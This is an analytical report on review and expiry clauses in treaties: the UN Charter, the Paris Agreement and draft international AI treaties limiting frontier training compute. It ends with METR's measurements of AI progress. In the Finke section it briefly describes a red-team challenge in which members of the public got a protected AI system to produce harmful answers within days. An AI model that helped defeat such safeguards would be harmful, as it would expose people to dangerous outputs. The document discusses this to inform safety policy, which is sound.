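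Under the United Nations Charter, if no review conference had met by the General Assembly's tenth session, the proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda. For that session only, a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council could approve it. At any other time, the proposal needed two thirds of the Assembly. Haner, who supports a review, describes this bargain as a promise to hold the conference within ten years, but the Charter guaranteed only that the proposal would be on the agenda.

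Governments had little enthusiasm for a conference by the tenth session in 1955. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* predicted outright opposition only from the Soviet bloc but noted reservations among Commonwealth, West European, Scandinavian and neutral countries. The department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* shows that Dulles, by then secretary of state, did not want the delay to look indefinite. He accepted that no conference could meet before 1958. In November the Assembly decided that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to arrange it. The Security Council agreed in December, despite a Soviet vote against.

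The appropriate time for a review never came. In 1959 most speakers on the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference thought a review would be useful but wanted to postpone it, according to a UN General Assembly report. In 1967 the committee recommended only that the Assembly keep it "in being" (UN General Assembly, *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference*, 1967). The Soviet delegate said at the 1967 meeting that there was no justification for a review.

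Members did amend the Charter during those years, by the ordinary procedure in Article 108. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 to 15 members. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members later ratified the change. Members then amended Article 109, the review clause they had never used, to raise the number of Security Council votes needed to call a conference from seven to nine. That amendment took effect in 1968, according to the United Nations treaty register.

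### What an optional review is worth

An optional review lets dissatisfied governments threaten to call one without forcing the other parties to make a decision on a fixed date. The NPT's parties had to decide on an extension in 1995, whatever the state of world politics. The Antarctic Treaty's parties faced no such decision in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, and will face none in 2048 unless one of them requests a review.

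The threat of a review has probably mattered most before governments signed. A distant way out helped persuade the United States to accept an open-ended mining ban, and a promise that they could discuss the veto again helped persuade smaller countries to accept it. There is much less evidence that any government has later won a concession by threatening to call a review. Negotiating records could show whether governments have done so in private, and if they have, the clauses are more useful than they appear.

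The threat of a review conference is also more useful to a government that can call one alone. Any one consultative party can call an Antarctic conference, but a Charter review needs the votes of 129 of the UN's 193 members and nine members of the Security Council. The Charter's drafters tried to make a review easier by putting the question on the agenda in 1955 and lowering the threshold, but no conference was held. Postponement left the veto intact, so governments that were content with it lost nothing by waiting.

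A review clause alone does not keep a treaty up to date. Antarctic rules changed because the consultative parties kept meeting and could add to them. The UN Charter changed in the 1960s through ordinary amendments. The veto, the main reason for including Article 109, has survived every attempt at reform.

### The campaign to use Article 109

Interest in a Charter review has grown since 2024. Brazil, India and South Africa jointly called for a conference in November 2024. Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 coalition launches at UNGA* (2025) describes the start of an international campaign in September 2025. Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed the idea that month. Former heads of state and government backed it in June 2026, according to Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026). In September 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi,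 told the General Assembly that members should review the Charter.

The five permanent members cannot veto holding a conference, but they can each block any change to the Charter, because it needs ratification by 129 members, including all five. Sceptics expect years of negotiation followed by a refusal, which could leave the UN weaker. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, replies that ordinary amendments face the same veto, so avoiding a conference does not avoid the problem. He also thinks a conference could achieve something without ratification, such as an agreement to apply a neglected rule in Article 27(3), which requires a country involved in a dispute to abstain from certain Security Council votes about it.

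Such an agreement would resemble the additional understandings of the BWC, but it would depend on the permanent members' cooperation. A country that ignores the abstention rule now could ignore a declaration repeating it. Ryan's more modest claim, that the declaration would make obstruction more politically damaging, is easier to accept.

Other governments fear that a conference would weaken existing commitments on human rights and gender equality. Heba Aly, who directs the campaign, replies in CIVICUS Lens' *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026) that attempts to roll back such commitments in the General Assembly have failed to win the two-thirds majority that a Charter change would need. Ryan points out that the thresholds for Charter change would not by themselves prevent a damaging non-binding declaration. He suggests that members limit the conference's scope in advance and open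 it by reaffirming the UN's purposes and principles. The Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (2026) also argues that a better-designed negotiation could overcome deadlock. Careful design might protect existing commitments, but it would not give the permanent members a reason to give up the veto.

The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* sets out the campaign's timetable, with an Assembly resolution in 2027 and a conference starting in 2030. Haner counts 148 countries that called for UN reform at the Assembly in September 2025, more than the 129 needed. But only a handful have endorsed a review conference, and many governments that want a larger Security Council may prefer to pursue it through the separate negotiations under way since 2009.

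## The Paris Agreement's stocktakes and five-year pledges

Governments have never called the review conferences that the Antarctic Treaty and the UN Charter allow. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change sets a fixed schedule for reconsidering national commitments, though not the treaty's text. Every five years, each party must submit a new plan for its emissions. The agreement's goal remains to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and try to limit it to 1.5°C.

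### How the cycle works

Governments call their plans nationally determined contributions, because each country chooses its own target. The cycle has four steps:

1. Each party submits a pledge 9 to 12 months before that year's climate conference, so that the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) has time to add the pledges up.
2. Every two years, each party reports its emissions and progress. Experts review the reports, and other governments can ask questions.
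3. Every five years, the parties carry out a global stocktake, which does not grade individual countries.
4. Two years after the stocktake, each party submits a new pledge, which should go further than its last one. This expectation is the ratchet.

The first stocktake ended in 2023, ahead of the pledges due in 2025. The second is due to end in 2028, ahead of the pledges due in 2030.

Only parts of this cycle are legally binding. UNFCCC has published the main articles, and UNFCCC (2025) restates the duty to take domestic measures.

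| Step | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Submit a pledge every five years | Binding. A conference decision, to which the treaty refers, sets the date |
| Take domestic measures aimed at meeting the pledge | Binding, but only as a duty to try |
| Meet the target | Not binding |
| Make each pledge stronger than the last | An expectation. The treaty uses "will" where binding duties use "shall" |
| Report on emissions and progress | Binding, with more freedom for the poorest countries and small islands |
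| Hold a stocktake every five years | Binding on the conference, unless it decides otherwise |
| Use the stocktake in the next pledge | It "shall inform" the pledge, but each government decides how |

In *The global stocktake*, Peeters (2021) classifies the stocktake as an obligation of result, meaning that the conference has to complete one but has a lot of discretion over how. A committee oversees compliance with the agreement but cannot punish anyone.

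### The first full turn

The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023. The parties agreed that they had made significant progress but were not on track to meet the agreement's goals. Some projections made before the Paris Agreement had put warming at 4°C. If countries fully carried out the pledges they had made by 2023, warming would be 2.1 to 2.8°C. Limiting it to 1.5°C would require global emissions to fall from 2019 levels by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035.

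The stocktake decision also called on parties to contribute to tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". No earlier UN climate conference had agreed to move away from all fossil fuels. However, the decision only requested these efforts and let each country decide its own contribution.

Only 13 of the 195 parties submitted new pledges by the deadline of 10 February 2025. One was the United States, which filed in December 2024, a month before President Trump began withdrawing it from the agreement. The later counts come from UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025); the secretariat's November update in UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025); the UN Development Programme (UNDP); and a draft decision from the 2026 climate conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision*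 (2026).

| Date | Parties with a new pledge |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | 13 |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 |

The annual conference prompted more governments to file than the deadline did. UNDP counted 53 submissions in November 2025, when the parties met in Brazil. More than 50 other governments had planned to file for that meeting but postponed until 2026 for political and operational reasons. The delays weakened the process, because the synthesis report for the conference covered only about 30 per cent of global emissions. The secretariat warned that this was too little to support broad global conclusions.

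Governments took some notice of the stocktake. In the 2025 report, 88 per cent of the parties covered wrote that the stocktake's results had informed their pledges, and 80 per cent specified how, according to Global Issues' *Global Emissions Falling Too Slowly, Expert Urges Renewables Push, Fair Finance* (2025). The share of those parties with economy-wide targets rose from 81 to 89 per cent.

The targets themselves were weak. The IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* found that the new pledges would cut emissions no faster each year than the previous round. *The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), by the Dutch environmental agency PBL, found only five pledges consistent with any of the reductions it considered for limiting warming to 1.5°C, although more fitted a 2°C limit.

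In October 2026 the UN secretariat analysed pledges from 154 countries. The pledges would cut global emissions by 6 per cent between 2019 and 2035, or by 9 per cent if countries also met their conditional targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. In November 2025 the secretariat had estimated a 12 per cent cut, but it still had to model many missing pledges and the United States had not yet left.

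### How much credit the cycle deserves

Projected warming has fallen since 2015, but the size of the fall depends on the starting point. The draft decision of 2026 puts projected warming at more than 4°C before the agreement, "according to some projections", and at about 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their plans, a fall of over 1.4°C. The Source's *The climate action emissions evidence* reports that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) starts from 3 to 3.5°C, which reduces the fall to between 0.4 and 0.9°C. Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* reports that projections based only on policies already in place have dropped by about 1°C.

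Most of this improvement came before the first stocktake. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses national climate policies, finds that collective action has essentially stalled for five years. It projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, slightly more than the group's 2.6°C projections from 2021 to 2024. The projection for countries' 2030 and 2035 targets stayed at 2.6°C after the new round of pledges. Only the projection that adds binding long-term targets improved, from 2.2 to 2.1°C.

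In 2025, UNEP's projection of warming if countries fully implement their pledges fell from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the improvement to changes in method and projects that the American withdrawal will cancel another 0.1°C. A year later, UNEP's projection was 2.6°C.

Cheaper technology is a rival explanation for the progress before 2021. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's text. Subsidies in Germany and China were lowering the price of solar panels before 2015. UNEP also sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but many governments would have adopted some of those policies without a pledge. Both explanations fit the slowdown reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), in which annual emissions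 growth fell from an average of 1.7 per cent in 1990–2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016.

The agreement probably deserves some credit for the first pledges, since governments prepared them for the Paris conference. There is little evidence so far that repeating the process makes governments go further. But one full cycle is a small sample, and a pledge made in 2025 has had little time to change what anyone builds.

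### When a party leaves or a conference fails

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined within months. President Trump started the second withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The United States thereby abandoned its pledges of 2021 and 2024. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing these targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming by the end of the century. Every other country's pledge remained in place, whereas the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended when the United States withdrew from it.

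At the 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, the remaining parties failed to adopt the main political decision, known as the Antalya pact. The European Union, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), which notes that the text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels, the best-known phrase from the first stocktake three years earlier. Many developing countries had been willing to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance.

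The failure left the cycle intact, and the parties adopted many other decisions. Unfinished items, including guidance on what pledges should contain, moved automatically to the next session's agenda under the conference's draft rules. Pledges are still due in 2030, and that duty stays in force without a vote.

The second stocktake began on 18 November, during the conference. *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31* (Roychowdhury, 2026) describes countries as agreeing that the world is off track but divided over who should pay. The stocktake will have to rely on older scientific assessments if the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, publishes its next reports after 2028. Governments have failed six times in a row to agree on a timetable for those reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

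### Could pledges limit weapons?

A self-chosen pledge is less risky in climate policy than in a security treaty because a shortfall does not immediately put another country in danger. If a country that produces 10 per cent of the world's emissions promises to cut them by a fifth and achieves half of that, global emissions are 1 per cent higher than if it had kept its promise, and the harm is spread across the world over decades.

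Suppose two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and both pledge to cut to 800. If only one does, the other will have a quarter more missiles. A government that expects this will wait for proof that the other side is cutting, or will promise only what it already intended to do. Climate policy has a milder version of this problem, which the European Union tries to address by charging for the carbon emitted in making certain imports.

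Reciprocity is the main obstacle to pledges in arms control. Under the Paris Agreement, some countries make part of their target conditional on outside help, and a nuclear power could similarly make its restraint conditional on a rival's. Putin made such an offer on New START's limits in 2025, but it led to no agreement.

A more successful precedent began in September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar Soviet measures. The two countries removed thousands of weapons from deployment without negotiating a treaty. But they did not agree on inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of failing to keep all its promises. Both leaders wanted to secure or retire these weapons as the Soviet Union weakened, so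 the exchange shows that pledges can work quickly when interests already align. It is much weaker evidence that pledges would restrain a government that wanted more weapons.

The second obstacle is verification. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, but they may not know that a secret weapons laboratory exists. By November 2026, 140 parties had submitted their first progress reports under the Paris Agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention's annual declarations drew a much weaker response in 2006. Even under the Paris system, governments do not have to report their military emissions. Health Policy Watch cites studies estimating that militaries produce roughly 5.5 per cent of global emissions, more than the whole of Russia. Governments that will not disclose how much fuel their armed forces burn are unlikely to volunteer details of their weapons.

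A ratchet also makes sense only if countries will always need to move in the same direction. Emissions have to keep falling, but a government's military needs depend on its rivals. The United States became less willing to keep New START's limits as China's arsenal grew, and a rule that each pledge must set a lower limit than the last would have given it more reason to leave. Such a rule can also encourage governments to offer small cuts at first, because those that cut deeply in the first round have less left to offer in the next.

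Security treaties could more easily adopt the Paris Agreement's practice of keeping a treaty in force whatever its reviews conclude. If New START had followed a Paris-style schedule, a failed stocktake would have left its limits and inspections legally in force. The limits would still have to be mutual and binding, with national pledges used only for further reductions. But governments that want faster disarmament would lose leverage, because they could not threaten to let the treaty expire, as some did before the NPT's extension in 1995.

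Pledges could also cover work that benefits a country even if its rivals do nothing. Improving security at laboratories reduces the risk of an accident at home, and clearing minefields makes the land usable. A government that set five-year targets for such work would not be left exposed if a rival broke its promise, and other governments could check much of the progress without seeing military secrets.

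## Review and expiry clauses in draft AI treaties

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at any given time, and Finke describes efforts to reach one as still at a very early stage. Researchers have drafted treaties, however, and most of the drafts would keep their limits in force whatever a review concluded. Finke's proposal would instead end its limits after five years unless the parties agreed otherwise.

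Most of the drafts cap the computation a developer may use to train an AI model and rely on tracking specialised chips to check compliance. The cap is only a rough proxy for danger, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. An AI treaty would therefore have to revise its cap after governments had signed, whereas New START could keep its limit of 1,550 warheads for 15 years.

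### A permanent agreement led by two governments

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. It aims to delay AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until developers can build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades. The agreement has no end date. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

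An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. The Council could admit other countries later, although MIRI's *Summary* notes that it might always consist of just those two. A technical body could change definitions and thresholds, but either Council member could veto its decisions. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's director-general could immediately change a threshold for 30 days.

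Under the MIRI draft, amendments to the main text would take effect once the Council agreed on them. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. The Vienna Convention's default rule is that an amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it. The MIRI draft does not give the other parties this protection, so a government could avoid a change it disliked only by withdrawing from the treaty.

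A government that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack the facilities.

Every three years the Council would invite all parties to a conference to review how the agreement is working. The draft gives the conference no power to change anything, so a deadlock there would do little direct harm.

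Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but the rule also makes the limits hard to tighten. Suppose that better algorithms made 10²⁴ operations dangerous and the director-general cut the limit to 10²³. After 30 days the old limit would return unless both governments approved the cut. The agreement is permanent, but its emergency measures have a sunset clause. Drafters could instead keep an emergency cut in place until both governments agreed to lift it, though both might refuse to give an official that much power.

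#### Whether consensus reviews adapted the nuclear treaty

Scher and colleagues use the NPT to show that a treaty can develop without amendments, writing that it "has been adapted" through consensus agreements at its five-yearly review conferences. The recent record does not support this. The reviews of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all failed, and the nuclear powers did not carry out most of the disarmament steps agreed in 2000 and 2010. The largest practical change to the treaty's operation, the Additional Protocol, came from the IAEA's board.

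The 1995 NPT conference supports the claim better, but the treaty required a decision on its future that year, and the MIRI draft has no such deadline. Scher and colleagues also cite the Biological Weapons Convention's confidence-building measures, which most members of that treaty were ignoring in 2006.

These precedents matter less because the MIRI draft relies on its Council and technical body to keep the limits current. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues also mention, is a better model. It has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments, and its members used that procedure to add Novichok agents to the treaty's lists in 2019. Members can also vote on disputed changes, whereas the MIRI draft lets either of two governments block them.

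### Drafts with wider membership or yearly reviews

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same three-year reviews and unlimited duration but shares power more widely. Its Executive Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the Council cannot reach consensus on a technical change within 24 hours, a majority decides. Amendments require every party's acceptance, but one that the Council recommends passes if no party rejects it within 90 days, so a government that does not respond is treated as having accepted.

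Majority voting would make it easier to tighten the limits, but the United States and China could then be outvoted on how their own companies train AI, which would make them harder to persuade to join. Neither could be outvoted under the version by Scher and colleagues, so it is more plausible that they would join, but less certain that the limits would keep up with advances in AI.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft of a global compute cap schedules the most frequent reviews. Its parties would hold a conference at least once a year to reconsider a ban that starts at 10²⁴ operations, but the draft does not explain how the conference would make decisions. It leaves later adjustments to an international agency, which could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The parties would still have to negotiate how to create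 the agency after signing, so in the first years a deadlocked conference might leave nobody able to change the threshold.

| Draft | End date | Scheduled review | Who can change the limits | Notice to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | None | Every 3 years | Technical body, unless the United States or China objects | 12 months |
| *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | None | Every 3 years | Technical staff, with a Council majority | 12 months |
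| Miotti and Wasil | None | At least yearly | An agency not yet created | 6 months |
| Finke | After 5 years, or 7 if extended | By the end of the term | The parties, on a new organisation's proposal | 4 months |

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to humanity, has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that ties restrictions to evidence instead of a date. The treaty would require strict oversight of AI development above a compute threshold. A network of government-backed AI safety institutes would audit developers and could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. This reverses the burden of proof in MIRI's proposal, because development would continue by default.

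### Finke's five-year term

Finke asks what should have to happen before governments loosen the limits, and calls such a test a relaxation condition. The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a treaty capping training computation, and that some country outside it could eventually catch up. It judges possible conditions by four standards:

- Accuracy means that the condition tracks the real level of risk, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper.
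- Verifiability means that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
- Sovereignty means that a government keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- Precedent means that similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The paper grades each type of condition as follows:

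| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A joint global project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
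| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

A fixed time limit scores well on verifiability because all parties can tell when it has expired, but it expires whether or not AI has become safer. Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but it is hard to define. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had treated the first result as proof of safety would have loosened its limits too early.

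The grades are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. A period without AI-related incidents gets a medium grade for accuracy, although Finke warns that safety under the limits may be weak evidence of safety without them. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose.

Finke proposes postponing the conditions for loosening limits on AI, because nobody yet knows how to write good conditions. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which mainly committed governments to research. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added binding limits on the chemicals that deplete ozone. Unlike the ozone treaties, Finke's proposal would impose the limits at once, because AI is developing much faster than the ozone problem did.

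A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. But an extension would also need their agreement, so a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the limits to lapse. Finke suggests that the approval of a chosen group of signatories could be enough. This would stop minor parties from blocking an agreement, but the group would surely include the United States and China, whose refusal matters most.

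#### How long a departing state should wait

Finke derives the four-month notice period from the time it takes to build a data centre. He considers a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site was 12 months. A signatory that gave notice when construction began could therefore be free of the limits by the time the other country's data centre was ready.

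Finke's four-month notice period protects a government that wants to leave, while the 12 months in the MIRI draft protect the governments that stay by giving inspectors time to remove the departing country's chips. Under Finke's clause, the United States or China could give notice for reasons of its own and resume large training runs four months later, perhaps in data centres it already had. If governments could detect a rival's construction early, they could accept a longer notice period without falling behind. Finke acknowledges that large-scale monitoring of computing power might make this possible.

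Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That treaty is an awkward precedent, because Japan ended it for all five members as soon as the minimum term allowed.

### The case for an end date

An end date may persuade governments to sign limits they would not accept permanently, as Switzerland's objections to an unlimited NPT suggest. Finke expects governments' views to change more quickly on AI than on most other subjects, which makes being able to leave more valuable. A fixed term could also shorten the negotiations, as Bearce and colleagues found for other agreements.

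A deadline would also press governments to decide whether the limits still made sense, though New START's parties let theirs pass without negotiating a successor. The NPT's non-nuclear members won some concessions in 1995 because the nuclear powers needed their support for an extension. An AI treaty could give smaller countries similar leverage if its renewal required their votes, but a deadline would do little for other countries if only the United States and China controlled renewal.

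### The case against one

Companies could spend the last years of a fixed-term treaty preparing to race. The MIRI draft would let them keep making and using AI chips under supervision, since people would still want to run existing models. If such a treaty expired, the hardware for a much larger training run would already be in place. A country leaving a warhead limit may need months to load more warheads onto its submarines, but an AI company could start training as soon as its chips were free. Finke notes that governments might have to extend the restrictions to cover these preparations, which would make the treaty harder to enforce.

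An expiry date would also let a company that expects to profit from the end of the limits concentrate its money and political contacts on one renewal decision. Campaigners for the limits could do the same, but they would have to persuade every government whose consent the renewal required, while their opponents would need only one to refuse.

Scher and colleagues' more basic objection is that five years may not be enough. They think a pause of that length might reduce the risk substantially but could still end before researchers know how to control superintelligence. If the research goes faster than expected, a permanent treaty can still be ended early, because the law of treaties lets the parties do so at any time by common consent.

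An end date therefore matters most when the major powers disagree about whether the danger has passed. A sunset clause lets the government that wants to resume development prevail, while a permanent treaty lets the one that wants to wait prevail, at least until the other withdraws. Anyone who thinks a mistake could cause human extinction has good reason to prefer a permanent treaty, but someone who thinks extinction very unlikely will worry more about the medical and economic benefits lost while the two governments argue.

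The answer also depends on how much an end date raises the chance that governments will sign a treaty at all. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of signing a permanent treaty, which would last 20 years, and a 30 per cent chance of signing a five-year treaty that they can renew repeatedly. Pursuing the permanent treaty would give two years of limits on average. Pursuing the five-year treaty would give more if each renewal had more than a one-in-four chance of success. If safety research needed ten unbroken years of limits, the five-year treaty would be more likely to provide them if its first renewal had more than a one-in-three chance. Nobody has good estimates of the real figures, but an end date that makes signing three times as likely could be worth a considerable risk of expiry.

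### Designs between permanence and expiry

Drafters could keep Finke's five-year deadline but reverse its default, so that if the parties missed it, the existing limits would continue until they agreed on relaxation conditions. Governments would still have to meet and consider the organisation's proposals, but none could end the limits by blocking those proposals. The drawback is that governments content with the limits would have little reason to bargain, as has happened under the NPT. A country that considered the limits unfair could only complain or withdraw.

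A clause modelled on the Washington Naval Treaty's could give such a country more influence. An AI treaty could bind its members for five years and then continue until one of them gave two years' notice. That notice would oblige all members to hold a conference within a year. Unlike New START's limits, the treaty's limits would not lapse if governments simply failed to act, and a dissatisfied government could force talks while the limits still applied. That government could also end the treaty on its own, so this design would suit governments that feared an accidental lapse more than a deliberate exit.

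Scher and colleagues describe a technical option in which manufacturers would build locks into new AI chips, so that the chips worked only with regular approval from several governments. If the treaty collapsed and the approvals stopped, the chips would shut down, so a government would gain little by waiting for the treaty to lapse. But each major power could disable much of the other's computing industry, perhaps during an unrelated crisis, and current security technology probably could not prevent owners from bypassing the locks. Finke's proposal assumes that no such system exists.

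Governments could also start with smaller promises. Scher and colleagues sketch one path in which the United States and China first issue a joint declaration and begin sharing information. They later notify each other of large training runs and test inspection methods together before accepting binding limits. This would reduce the need for an end date, because governments would have some experience of the arrangement before committing permanently. It would also leave AI development unrestricted in the meantime.

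### The political proposals of 2026

Politicians and company leaders have begun to call for restraint, mostly without addressing how long it should last. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four parts: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is used for good. The announcement contains no duration, expiry date or review schedule. Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), so slow negotiations could also delay that law.

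If the compact is a statement of principles, it may not need an expiry date, since governments could stop following it whenever they liked. A review date would be more useful, because it would give governments a set occasion to ask each other what they had done. G20 leaders already meet every year and could put the question on their agenda.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November and set out principles for legislation (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Under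 the speed limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Unlike a treaty's term, that wait would begin again with each major advance, so the rule would have no single expiry date for companies to prepare for. But development would resume after each wait, whereas the MIRI draft would keep its limits until the Council agreed to change them.

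Amodei considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might take the lead. Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and gives the MIRI draft as one example. If Lifland is right about the time required, Finke's five years would probably need at least one renewal, which would depend on American and Chinese leaders who may not have negotiated the treaty.

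## How often an AI treaty would need review

The draft AI treaties would have governments review the treaties' limits every year, every three years or within a five-year term. Whether those intervals are short enough depends on how fast AI changes.

### The pace of change

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the system is expected to complete half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*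 (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

At that rate, the horizon doubles 12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.3 times a year, growing about tenfold. The other rows of the table use the slower rates that *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives for earlier periods.

| Doubling time | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
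| 210 days (long-run rate) | 3-fold | 11-fold | 37-fold | 400-fold |
| 185 days (2024) | 4-fold | 15-fold | 60-fold | 900-fold |
| 135 days (2025) | 7-fold | 43-fold | 280-fold | 12,000-fold |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 100,000-fold |

The fastest and slowest growth rates give results that differ by a factor of three after one year and a factor of 250 after five. A government planning a five-year review would therefore have little idea what to expect by the time of the review, even if it were sure that growth would stay exponential.

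The five-year figures would also be impossible to measure. A horizon of 20 hours would grow to two million hours, or about 1,000 years of one person's full-time work, and nobody could time a person on such a task. METR already has trouble with much shorter tasks. As of January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not represent the same amount of progress each time, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

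METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success. Models do worse on work that needs judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research work. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times longer than the one Naam derived from OpenAI's data.

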